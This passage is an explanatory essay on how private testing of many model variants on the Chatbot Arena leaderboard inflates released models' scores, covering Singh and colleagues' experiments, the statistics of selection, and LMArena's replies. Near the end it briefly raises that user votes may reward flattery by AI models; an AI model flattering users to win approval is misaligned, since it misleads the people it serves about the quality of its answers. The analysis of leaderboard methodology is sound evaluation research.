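Chatbot Arena shows how large the hidden population can be. The leaderboard let companies test unreleased models under anonymous names and did not require them to publish the results. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, looked for such models between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the separate leaderboard for vision models raised Meta's total to 43. If a company tests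 27 variants and releases one, the released variant has a relative fitness of 27 and the other 26 have a fitness of zero. Someone who counts only released models can't detect this selection, because the 26 rejected variants are missing from the count.

To measure how much luck affects the choice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the leaderboard without telling its operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

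LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism that a company can pick the copy that scored highest by chance. The intervals extended about 21 points in each direction. If they are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high by luck.

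The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, but they give the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

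Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose the 27 variants' true scores also have a standard deviation of 11 points. Their measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 15.6, and the best is about 31 points above the average, so the selection term on the original test is +31. When new users vote on the winner, about half of that advantage disappears in the transmission term, as the whole gain did in the noisy test of checkpoints. The other half remains because it comes from the winner's higher true score.

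LMArena considers the real half of the gain a benefit, because the leaderboard has helped a company find its best model. That view is reasonable if votes measure what users need, but votes may also reward flattery.

Rejected variants can also affect a company's later models if it trains on the prompts they collected. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant on the leaderboard to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, they raised the proportion of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be different.

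Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena said that all companies could already test as many models as its capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. An earlier reply from LMArena had disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who argued that withholding scores hides useful information about how well companies build models. The provisional label addresses the part of the winning model's advantage that comes from luck, but the losing models' scores remain unpublished.
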